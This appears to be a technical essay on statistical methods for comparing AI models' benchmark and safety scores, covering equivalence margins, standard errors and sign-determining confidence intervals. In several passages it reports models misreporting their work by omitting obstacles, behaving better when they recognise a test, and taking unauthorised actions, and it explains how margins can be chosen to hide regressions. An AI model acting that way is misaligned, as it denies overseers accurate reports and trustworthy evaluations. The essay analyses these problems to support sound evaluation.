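In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes the model as "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations, without giving a margin for "on par". The card also says that a regression on hateful content in the image tests "is not statistically significant". This only tests whether the difference is zero, so the regression could still be large enough to matter. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help), so readers can apply their own margins there.

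Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses similar language in its executive summary. It describes Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models. The summary doesn't give the size of either difference. It describes a small drop in factual accuracy as "within error bars", which implies an interval but no margin for how large a drop would matter.

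In an earlier card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 performed "broadly comparably" to two older models against attacks on agents, citing as an example that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between theirs. This is closer to a definition because it makes the gap between the older models an informal margin, though that gap could be very wide.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. Its headline finding, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The headline gives no margin for "similarly". Mowshowitz objects for a different reason. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground. GPT-6.2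 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. A margin for test scores can't correct for a model that behaves differently outside the test.

Some research papers state margins, mostly to show equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, so the paper calls the versions "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The margin matches the tolerance used to calibrate the puzzles' difficulty. It is suitable for claiming that the two versions are about equally hard, but would be far too wide for ranking models.

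*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter margin of 2 points to check whether compression has changed a model's accuracy. It calculates that an equivalence test with 80% power needs 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These counts look too low. At the 14% rate of disagreement the paper reports for MMLU, two equally accurate models would have only about a 60% chance of passing with 2,164 questions, and would need about 3,000 for an 80% chance. The largest version of GPQA has 546 questions, which is fewer than even the 749 calculated.

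### Choosing a margin to hide a regression

The choice of margin can often determine the conclusion. Suppose a new model's score drops by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The drop counts as a material regression if the margin is 0.5 points or less, and as negligible if the margin is 2.5 points or more. A developer who has seen the result can therefore pick a margin of 3 points and report no meaningful change.

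Small losses can also accumulate. If the margin is 2 points and each of five releases scores 1 point lower than the one before, no release is materially worse than its predecessor, but the fifth is 5 points worse than the original model. Also comparing each release with a fixed older model would reveal the accumulated loss.

Abandoning margins would not remove the arbitrariness, because the number of test items would then largely determine which regressions appear in the report.

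The usual safeguard is to fix the margin before seeing the results. Blume and colleagues argue that this prevents researchers from rationalising mediocre findings afterwards. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, instead used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed. The paper labels the analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

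A dated document is weak evidence that AI developers chose their margins without knowing the results, because they can test a model repeatedly during training and may know its approximate scores long before the final evaluation. They should set margins before scoring the first version of the model, or reuse those from the previous report.

An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already ran alignment tests on Astra, could set the margins instead. It would need to know how heavily people use the model, but should not see the new scores. An outsider also set the *PRISM* margin, but did so too late for independence to help.

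Developers can also publish the margins that their data support. The largest margin at which they can claim a material difference is roughly the estimate's size minus 1.645 standard errors. For equivalence, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which its test passes, which for most estimates is the estimate's size plus 1.645 standard errors. For the 1.5-point drop, these limits are 0.5 and 2.5 points. Developers should publish both limits even when they have fixed a margin in advance, because doing so takes almost no work and makes it easy to spot a margin chosen to suit the result.

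For a single metric chosen beforehand, a reader can safely use the published limit with any margin, because a 95% confidence bound covers all margins at once. This no longer holds when the reader picks the largest results from a long list. Suppose a report covers 40 independent metrics, each with a true difference of 3 points and a standard error of 0.5, and lists the largest supported margin for each. About two of the 40 listed margins will exceed 3 points by chance. A reader who quotes the four largest will usually include those two, so on average about half of the quoted claims will be false.

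The 5% error rate applied to a margin fixed in advance. But these margins are estimates, and the reader has picked the one most favored by chance. A list of separate limits is not enough to control errors at several margins at once. If the reader had fixed a margin of 2 points in advance, every improvement declared from the same data would have been correct.

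## How uncertain is a single benchmark difference?

With a margin of 2 points, an observed lead of 4 points is material if its standard error is 0.8 points but inconclusive if the standard error is 1.8 points. A mistake in the standard error can therefore change the verdict. The correct value depends on whether both models attempted the same items, whether the items resemble one another and how many times each model ran. Even a correct standard error covers only random error and does not account for faults such as leaked test questions.

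### Subtracting item by item

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, attempt the same 500 tasks. A solves 320 and B solves 300, so A leads by 4 percentage points. For each task, let d be A's score minus B's score.

| Result | Tasks | d |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 270 | 0 |
| Only A solves it | 50 | +1 |
| Only B solves it | 30 | −1 |
| Neither solves it | 150 | 0 |

The average of d, written d̄, is 20/500 = 0.04, which is the 4-point lead. The paired standard error treats the 500 values of d as one sample. Miller gives the formula

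SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

For right-or-wrong answers, the variance of d is almost exactly the share of tasks that only one agent gets right, minus the square of the lead. Here the variance is 0.16 − 0.0016 ≈ 0.158, so the standard error is √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points.

An analyst who has only the two total scores must combine their separate standard errors, 2.15 and 2.19 points, which gives √(2.15² + 2.19²) = 3.1 points. Pairing reduces the standard error as much as tripling the number of tasks would. With a margin of 2 points, it lowers the smallest lead that counts as material from 7.1 points to 4.9.

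Pairing works because the agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items, then

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

When the two standard errors are equal and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example for this case gives a reduction of a third, which is an arithmetic error. With the correct value, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from his estimate of 969 to about 730.

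Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of one model's own score, as it would be if r = 0.5. When a developer publishes only total scores, readers can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. For a model that solves 79% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, this estimate is 1.8 points. A rival would then have to lead by about 4 points to show that it is better by more than a 1-point margin. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so this rule of thumb may not hold for safety metrics.

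### Items that share a passage

The paired formula assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong at once. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ),

where c runs over the passages and i over the questions about each one. If the deviations within a passage are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, the whole passage counts as a single item.

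Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models' scores. On DROP it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,040 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed. These are standard errors of single scores. Part of the effect may cancel in a difference between two models, because a hard passage lowers both scores. Analysts should therefore apply the formula directly to the differences.

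Accounting for clustering among questions can make a statistically significant lead non-significant. In Miller's fictional comparison, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent would give a paired standard error of about 0.95 points, and the lead would be significant (p ≈ 0.004). With the clustered standard error of 1.7 points, the lead is not significant.

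Coding tasks from one software project can form a cluster in the same way, as can harmful prompts that an evaluator wrote from one template. Wang's rule of thumb makes no allowance for clusters, so it is too optimistic for such benchmarks. (Correlation between different benchmarks doesn't change the standard error of either one.)

### New items and new runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, includes two runs of GPT-5 mini on the same 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. These 48 changes happened to split evenly between gains and losses. If each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the two pass rates would typically have differed by about 2.5 points.

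Miller splits the variance of a difference into a part from the choice of items and a part from the runs:

SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n.

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the models' long-run success rates varies from item to item. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on one item varies between runs, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. Adding runs shrinks only the σ² terms, while adding items shrinks all three terms.

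In the 500-task example, suppose ω² is 0.05 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.108. With equal numbers of runs for both agents, the results are:

| Runs per task | Standard error (points) | Smallest material lead at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The analyst has to average each task's ten runs and then calculate the standard error over the 500 averages. Treating the 5,000 runs as independent tasks would give a standard error of 0.56 points, about half the correct value.

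Wang found that once models are paired, run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of the remaining uncertainty. On HumanEval, for two models that solve about half the problems, pairing lowers the standard error from 6 points to 4. Averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 1 and 2. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found the reverse for four models answering questions in several languages. Resampling the test questions moved a model's score by 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, and repeating the run moved it by 0.4 to 0.8. Much of the disagreement is probably because they measured each model's own score, in which the difficulty of the questions doesn't cancel.

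For coding agents, variation between runs can produce many of the gains that developers announce. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up combined a model, a temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). The best and worst of a set-up's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

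Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model's answers repeatable, but the scores in these experiments varied about as much as before. It also changed what the evaluators were measuring, since the coding model DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. Miller likewise advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs gives the same numbers if the 500 tasks are fixed. Repeating runs on the same tasks cannot show that a gain extends to other tasks.

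*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) calls the two targets benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The true difference θ is a difference in generalized accuracy, so its standard error has to account for variation across both items and runs, and error bars that show only the spread between runs are too short.

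Item-level results give the best estimate of the variation between runs. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each. Estimates of the run variance from the five total scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates from each question's five answers.

### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true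 score.

The normal-theory 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When a model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. With ten questions and true scores spread evenly, this happens in two datasets out of eleven, so coverage cannot exceed 82%. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same flaw.

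The 92.5% is an average over all true scores, and coverage falls short mostly near the ends of the scale. With 100 questions, the exact coverage is 94% if the true score is 50% but only 88% if it is 95%. The shortfall therefore matters most for small benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, and for rare failures.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true score θ that satisfies

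|s − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

so the standard error comes from the candidate score θ and not from the observed score s. If a model answers all 15 questions of a maths contest correctly, the normal-theory interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

For a difference between two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible, updates on the results, draws many plausible pairs of rates and takes the middle 95% of their differences. Modelling the correlation between the two models' answers to the same questions gives narrower intervals. In simulations of small paired and clustered benchmarks, normal-theory intervals contained the true value less often than their stated level, even with the correct paired or clustered formula. The matching Bayesian intervals did not have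 this problem. The usual objection to the Bayesian method is that its starting assumption is arbitrary. When Bowyer and colleagues deliberately made that assumption wrong, the intervals tended to be too wide on small datasets, which makes a false claim of a difference less likely.

They accept that normal-theory intervals are adequate with thousands of items. Miller's formulas are therefore still suitable for large benchmarks such as MMLU, but not for a contest with 15 questions.

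### Zero failures do not mean a zero failure rate

Safety tests often record no failures at all. The estimated standard error is then zero, whether the evaluators ran ten tests or ten thousand. A usable bound comes from the probability of seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

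After 300 tests without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To show that severe actions occur fewer than 50 times per million tasks, they would need about 60,000 clean tests. The exact two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues describe, allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end after n clean tests is about 3.7/n.

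Suppose neither of two models fails in 1,000 tests. The estimated difference in failure rates and its standard error are both zero, so an equivalence test that relies on that standard error would call the difference negligible at any margin. But the new model's failure rate could be as high as 0.3% while the old model's is zero, so the data support calling the difference negligible only for margins of about 0.3 percentage points or more.

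Evaluators also need an exact method when there are only a few failures. If the new model fails five times in 1,000 tests and the old one never does, the normal-theory test against zero gives p ≈ 0.025. But if the models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and all five would come from the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. If the margin is a doubling of the failure rate, then at the edge of the null band each failure has a two-thirds chance of coming from the new model. All five come from it with probability (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13, so the evaluators cannot declare a material worsening. This calculation assumes independent failures, and five failures on variants of one prompt are much weaker evidence.

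### A bias of 1.5 points

A standard error covers only errors that average out over many items. It doesn't include bias, which pushes every estimate in the same direction and remains however many items the evaluators add.

Leaked test items are a common cause of inflated scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Suppose 5% of the items were in the new model's training data but not in the old model's. If the new model solves 90% of those items instead of the 60% it would otherwise solve, its score rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points.

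Suppose its true lead is 1 point, well inside a 2-point margin. With the bias from the leak, the estimates centre on 2.5 points. At a standard error of 0.8, an estimate must reach 3.3 points to count as material, and 15% of estimates wrongly do so. At a standard error of 0.2, the threshold falls to 2.33 points and the probability of a wrong verdict rises to 80%. At 0.1, a wrong verdict is almost certain. Without the leak, the probability would be 0.2% in the first case and practically zero in the others. A larger benchmark makes this mistake more likely because it reduces the standard error but leaves the bias in place.

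Keeping the questions private reduces the risk. NIST has launched an evaluation programme that uses blind test data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### When the judge changes

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out that changing this judge can change a score even if the answers stay the same. They compared judges of different sizes and versions on four datasets and found that judge upgrades are not interchangeable. Asking the same judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated.

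Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how grades change when evaluators replace a judge with a newer version or a higher tier. The old and new judges graded the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows the change in the average grade in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the new judge was stricter.

| Change of judge | 48 reference proposals | Wider set |
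|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.45 | +0.73 |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | −0.42 | not tested |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter. The direction of Gemma's shift is uncertain, because the shift on the reference proposals was not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and the interval on the wider set includes zero. The other shifts are large compared with a typical margin. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, Qwen's shift would add 5 points to every model's average.

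The average also doesn't show worse problems. The new Mistral judge gave the same grade to 93% of the proposals in the wider set, although its written comments differed from proposal to proposal. A team that used this judge to select the best 30% of proposals would have changed 59% of its selection. Gemma 4 graded weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher.

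If a developer compares a new model's grades with grades that an older judge gave its predecessor, the difference between the models includes the whole shift between judges. The International Network recommends using the same graders and criteria for every model. Regrading both models' saved answers with one judge cancels a uniform shift like Qwen's, but not a change like Gemma's. With Gemma, the gap between weak and strong proposals grew by 1.23 standard deviations, so the measured gap between two models can depend on which version of the judge grades them.

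Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on reference items before using it. If the judge's grades bunch together, evaluators should not use that judge. If the ranking changes, they should regrade everything, and if only the average moves, they can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data. The check gave the expected diagnosis for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it works.

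### Weak elicitation and test awareness

Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities, for instance with suitable prompts and tools. Poor elicitation underestimates what the model can do. A comparison is biased if a developer spends weeks tuning prompts for its new model but runs the old one with default settings. The effect can exceed a margin of 2 points, as the temperature setting alone changed DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Identical settings are not always fair either, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

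*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety also depends on whether a model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and concluded that evaluators need to test both.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose two models each take an unauthorised action in 4% of real tasks. The old model never recognises a test, while the new one recognises half of them and takes no unauthorised actions in those. The measured rate is then 4% for the old model and 2% for the new one, even though their rates in real use are the same. This is a practical concern because GPT-6.2 Astra has shown signs of test awareness.

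If evaluators can show that a bias is at most B points in either direction, they can account for it by testing against δ + B instead of δ. With a margin of 2 points, a possible bias of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.2, a lead must reach about 3.8 points. They can estimate B for a changed judge by regrading old answers, and for leaked items by comparing scores on published and newly written questions. The bias from test awareness is harder to estimate this way because a model may recognise the additional tests too, so evaluators would need evidence from real use.

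## How can a confidence interval leave the null band sooner?

Suppose a new model leads an old one by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a margin of 2. The test of the interval null hypothesis gives p ≈ 0.04, so the analyst can declare a material difference. But the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 5.0 points, which overlaps the null band, so the two results would look inconsistent to readers.

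The symmetric interval and the test disagree because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the test allows almost all of its 5% for estimates that are too high. An analyst can build a 95% interval that divides the errors as the test does. For the same data, that interval runs from 2.1 to 5.0 points, entirely outside the null band.

"Early exit" is not a standard term for this property. Most of the literature deals with a band of zero width, where leaving the band means establishing which model is better. Weinstein and Yekutieli call their intervals "sign-determining", and the property also appears in the titles of *Confidence Intervals with More Power to Determine the Sign* (Benjamini, Hochberg and Stark, 1998) and *Simultaneous confidence intervals uniformly more likely to determine signs* (Benjamini, Madar and Stark, 2013). Statisticians also call such intervals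 non-equivariant, because their shape changes with the estimate. The zero-width case is easier to follow, and extending it to a wider band takes only a small change.

### Building an interval from acceptance regions

Let y again be the estimated difference, measured in standard errors. For each possible true difference θ, the analyst chooses an acceptance region A(θ), a range of estimates that contains y with probability 95% if θ is the true difference. The confidence interval for an observed y consists of every θ whose region contains y, plus any values needed to fill gaps between them. Since y falls in the true difference's region 95% of the time, the interval contains the true difference at least that often. This holds for any choice of regions, so the analyst can change their shape.

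The symmetric interval contains every θ whose region, from θ − 1.96 to θ + 1.96, includes the estimate. If the estimate is 1.9, the interval contains zero, because the region for θ = 0 runs from −1.96 to 1.96. It does not contain −0.1, because the region for θ = −0.1 runs only from −2.06 to 1.86. The interval's lower end is 1.9 − 1.96 = −0.06.

The interval lies entirely above zero only when y exceeds the upper end of the region for zero and for every negative θ. With symmetric regions, the highest of these upper ends is 1.96, so the interval excludes zero once y passes 1.96. To exclude zero at a smaller y, the analyst must lower the upper ends of those regions. This removes some probability from each region, so the lower ends must also move down to bring the total back to 95%.

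The extreme version moves the lower end of every region to minus infinity. Each region then contains every estimate below θ + 1.645, and the interval runs from y − 1.645 to infinity. The interval excludes zero when y is at least 1.645, but it gives no upper limit on the difference, so it can never show that the new model is worse.

### Pratt's interval

In 1961 the statistician John Pratt used one-sided regions whose direction depends on the sign of θ. The region for a negative θ contains every estimate below θ + 1.645, and the region for a positive θ contains every estimate above θ − 1.645.

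He arrived at these regions by asking which interval is shortest on average when the true difference is zero. Frostig, Panagiotou and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Preferring Confidence Intervals*, restate the identity he used:

expected length = ∫ P_θ(y ∈ A(τ)) dτ.

Here θ is the true difference and τ is any other value. The interval includes τ when τ's acceptance region contains the estimate, so the interval's average length is the probability of this happening, summed over all τ. The average length at θ = 0 is smallest when each region contains as little as possible of the estimate's probability around zero. One-sided regions that extend away from zero do this best, reducing the average length at θ = 0 from 3.92 standard errors to 3.33.

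Like the one-sided interval, Pratt's interval determines the direction once the estimate reaches 1.645 standard errors, and it has a finite upper end at y + 1.645. But its lower end never rises above zero. If a model leads by 6 standard errors, the interval runs from 0 to 7.6, whereas the symmetric interval starts at 4.0. The length grows without limit as the estimate grows, which Pratt considered unattractive.

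### How ψ divides the 5%

Benjamini, Hochberg and Stark proposed two compromises. Their modified Pratt interval limits the length of the acceptance regions, and so the length of the interval. Their quasi-conventional interval matches the symmetric interval when the estimate is large and changes only the end nearer zero when it is small. They say it keeps most of a one-sided interval's power while staying short, and the analyst does not have to choose a direction in advance.

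Weinstein and Yekutieli control the quasi-conventional interval with a number ψ (psi), from ½ up to but not including 1. For a true difference just above zero, the region leaves out a probability of ψα below and (1 − ψ)α above, where α is the permitted error of 5%. Its ends are therefore −c̄ and c̃, with

c̄ = Φ⁻¹(1 − ψα) and c̃ = Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − ψ)α),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. At ψ = 0.7 the region leaves out 3.5% below and 1.5% above, and runs from −1.81 to 2.17. For a true difference just below zero it is the mirror image, from −2.17 to 1.81.

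Once the estimate reaches 1.81, the interval contains only positive differences, because no negative difference is compatible with the estimate. The interval's lower limit stays at zero until the estimate reaches 2.17, because very small positive differences are still compatible with estimates up to that point.

An interval that excluded zero at every estimate beyond ±1.81 would miss a true difference of exactly zero 7% of the time. Weinstein and Yekutieli avoid this by distinguishing only "positive" from "zero or negative". If the interval still includes zero for estimates between −1.81 and −2.17, it misses a true zero only when the estimate is above 1.81 (3.5% of the time) or below −2.17 (1.5%), which totals 5%.

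A larger ψ makes the interval leave the null band sooner but also makes it longer. The table also gives the chance of showing that the new model is better when its true lead is 2.5 standard errors.

| ψ | Interval excludes negative values from | Lower end leaves zero at | Longest interval above zero | Chance of showing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 1.81 | 2.17 | 4.13 | 75% |
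| 0.85 | 1.72 | 2.43 | 4.39 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 1.67 | 2.81 | 4.77 | 80% |
| Pratt's interval, the limit as ψ approaches 1 | 1.645 | never | no limit | 80% |

Raising ψ from 0.5 to 0.85 adds seven percentage points of power, most of the possible gain, and makes the longest interval 12% longer. Raising ψ further adds at most two more points and rapidly widens the range of estimates for which the interval's lower end stays at zero.

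Weinstein and Yekutieli used ψ = 0.85 on the 382,362 correlations in the brain-imaging data. After they adjusted for the number of correlations, symmetric intervals determined the direction of 18,844, compared with 36,131 for their own interval and 43,804 for Pratt's. About a quarter of the 36,131 intervals had zero as an endpoint, as did all of Pratt's.

### Widening the intervals that nobody prints

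Those figures come from Weinstein and Yekutieli's modified quasi-conventional interval. Their method reports an interval only when it determines the direction, so an interval that contains both positive and negative values never appears in the report. The reader therefore loses nothing when the analyst widens such intervals to sharpen the ones that do appear.

The modification keeps the lower end of the region at −c̄ for all moderately large positive differences, instead of letting it rise with θ:

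A(θ) = (−c̄, g(θ)) for 0 < θ ≤ c̄ + 1.96,

where g(θ) = θ + Φ⁻¹(0.95 + Φ(−c̄ − θ)). For larger θ the region is the symmetric one, and for negative θ it is the mirror image.

At θ = 1 and ψ = 0.7, the original quasi-conventional region runs from −0.81 to 3.17. The modified region starts lower, at −1.81. The probability this adds at the bottom can be removed from the top, so the modified region ends at 2.67. An estimate of 3 therefore rules out a true difference of 1 under the modified version but not under the original.

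The next table compares the 95% intervals for four estimates, with ψ = 0.7 where it applies. All values are in standard errors.

| Interval | Estimate 1.7 | Estimate 1.9 | Estimate 2.5 | Estimate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.26 to 3.66 | −0.06 to 3.86 | 0.54 to 4.46 | 4.04 to 7.96 |
| One-sided | 0.06 to ∞ | 0.26 to ∞ | 0.86 to ∞ | 4.36 to ∞ |
| Pratt | 0 to 3.34 | 0 to 3.54 | 0 to 4.14 | 0 to 7.64 |
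| Quasi-conventional | −0.11 to 3.66 | 0 to 3.86 | 0.33 to 4.46 | 4.04 to 7.96 |
| Modified quasi-conventional | −3.77 to 3.77 | 0 to 3.86 | 0.81 to 4.46 | 4.04 to 7.96 |

The modified interval excludes zero sooner than the symmetric interval, and at an estimate of 2.5 it is also more informative because its lower end is higher. Among the printed intervals, it does worse than the symmetric one only for estimates between 1.96 and 2.17, where its lower end is still zero while the symmetric interval's is at most 0.21. At 2.17, the modified interval's lower end jumps to 0.36.

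The widening shifts errors from unreported intervals to reported ones. Suppose the true difference is 1. The symmetric interval misses it 5% of the time, but about half of those misses come from estimates so low that the interval also contains zero, and the analyst would not report it. The modified interval misses only when it would be reported, so the whole 5% can fall on reported intervals. Weinstein and Yekutieli confirmed this in a simulation of 300 differences, in which they allowed an average of 5% of the reported intervals to miss. The miss rate was only 1.8% with the original quasi-conventional interval, which was therefore stricter than necessary, and 4.8% with the modified version.

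### Leaving a band from −δ to δ

For a band with a positive margin, the interval must contain only values above δ or only values below −δ before the analyst prints it. Weinstein and Yekutieli adapt their regions to this aim and call the result MQC_δ. For θ from zero upwards, the regions are:

- from −(δ + c̄) to δ + c̄, if θ is at most δ;
- from −(δ + c̄) to g_δ(θ), if θ is between δ and δ + c̄ + 1.96;
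- from θ − 1.96 to θ + 1.96, if θ is larger.

The function g_δ(θ) = θ + Φ⁻¹(0.95 + Φ(−δ − c̄ − θ)) again gives each region a probability of 95%. Negative differences have mirror-image regions.

The constant c̄ now depends on δ. The condition for it in the 2016 version of the paper contains a misprint, but the correct one follows from the coverage requirement. If the true difference is exactly δ, the estimate has to fall between −(δ + c̄) and δ + c̄ with probability 95%. Subtracting δ from both limits gives

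Φ(c̄) − Φ(−2δ − c̄) = 0.95.

For δ = 1 the solution is c̄ ≈ 1.646, so the interval leaves the band at an estimate of 2.65, compared with 2.96 for the symmetric interval. In Weinstein and Yekutieli's illustration, which uses a 90% interval and δ = 0.5, their interval leaves the band at 1.84 and the symmetric one at 2.14.

The interval leaves the band when the estimate reaches 2.65, exactly where the interval-null test starts to reject, because the region for θ = δ is the set of estimates that the test does not reject. No 95% interval that treats the two directions alike can leave the band sooner. An interval that leaves in either direction excludes δ, and when δ is the true difference, a 95% interval may exclude it at most 5% of the time. An earlier exit would raise that rate above 5%.

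This version has no ψ for the same reason. With a band of zero width, the analyst could count zero as part of the negative side, so the interval didn't have to exclude it in both directions. When the band has positive width, the interval has to exclude both edges whichever way it leaves, which fixes c̄. If δ is zero, the formula gives 1.96 and the interval leaves no earlier than the symmetric one. It leaves 0.28 standard errors earlier at δ = 0.5 and 0.31 earlier at δ = 1, and the difference hardly changes after that.

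In the coding comparison, with a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2, the interval leaves the band at an estimate of 3.32 points instead of 3.57. The intervals in points are:

| Estimated lead | Symmetric interval | Early-exit interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1.33 to 4.47 | −4.88 to 4.88 (not printed) |
| 3.4 | 1.83 to 4.97 | 2.08 to 4.97 |
| 4.0 | 2.43 to 5.57 | 2.68 to 5.57 |
| 8.0 | 6.43 to 9.57 | 6.43 to 9.57 |

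Just outside the band, the early-exit interval is shorter than the symmetric one. It reaches 1.645 standard errors below the estimate and 1.96 above it, so its length is 3.61 standard errors instead of 3.92. Only the unprinted intervals are longer than their symmetric counterparts. For very large leads, the two versions are identical.

These exit points assume a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error. Benjamini, Hochberg and Stark also provide constants for t-distributed statistics, which analysts use when they estimate the standard error from a small sample. Weinstein and Yekutieli leave extending their modified interval to an unknown standard error for future work. For a safety test with only a few failures, an evaluator would have to build the acceptance regions from exact probabilities.

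### Mixing intervals breaks the 95%

Evaluation reports often show an interval for every metric, including those with no material difference. The early-exit interval is badly suited to such reports. For the lead of 2.9 points, it runs from −4.9 to 4.9, which is much less informative than the data themselves.

Printing early-exit intervals for the declared metrics and symmetric ones for the rest reduces coverage below 95%. Suppose the true lead is 4 points. The early-exit interval misses it when the estimate is above 5.32 points, which happens 5% of the time. The symmetric interval misses it when the estimate is below 2.43, which happens another 2.5% of the time, so the printed interval is wrong in 7.5% of cases. The early-exit interval can miss on high estimates 5% of the time and still have 95% coverage only because it is wide enough at low estimates to include the true value, and the mixture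 replaces those wide intervals with symmetric ones.

An evaluator who wants an interval for every metric can report symmetric intervals and put the test's result in a separate column. The interval and the test result will occasionally conflict, in this example when the estimate is between 3.32 and 3.57 points. Alternatively, the evaluator can report early-exit intervals for the declared metrics and only estimates and standard errors for the others.

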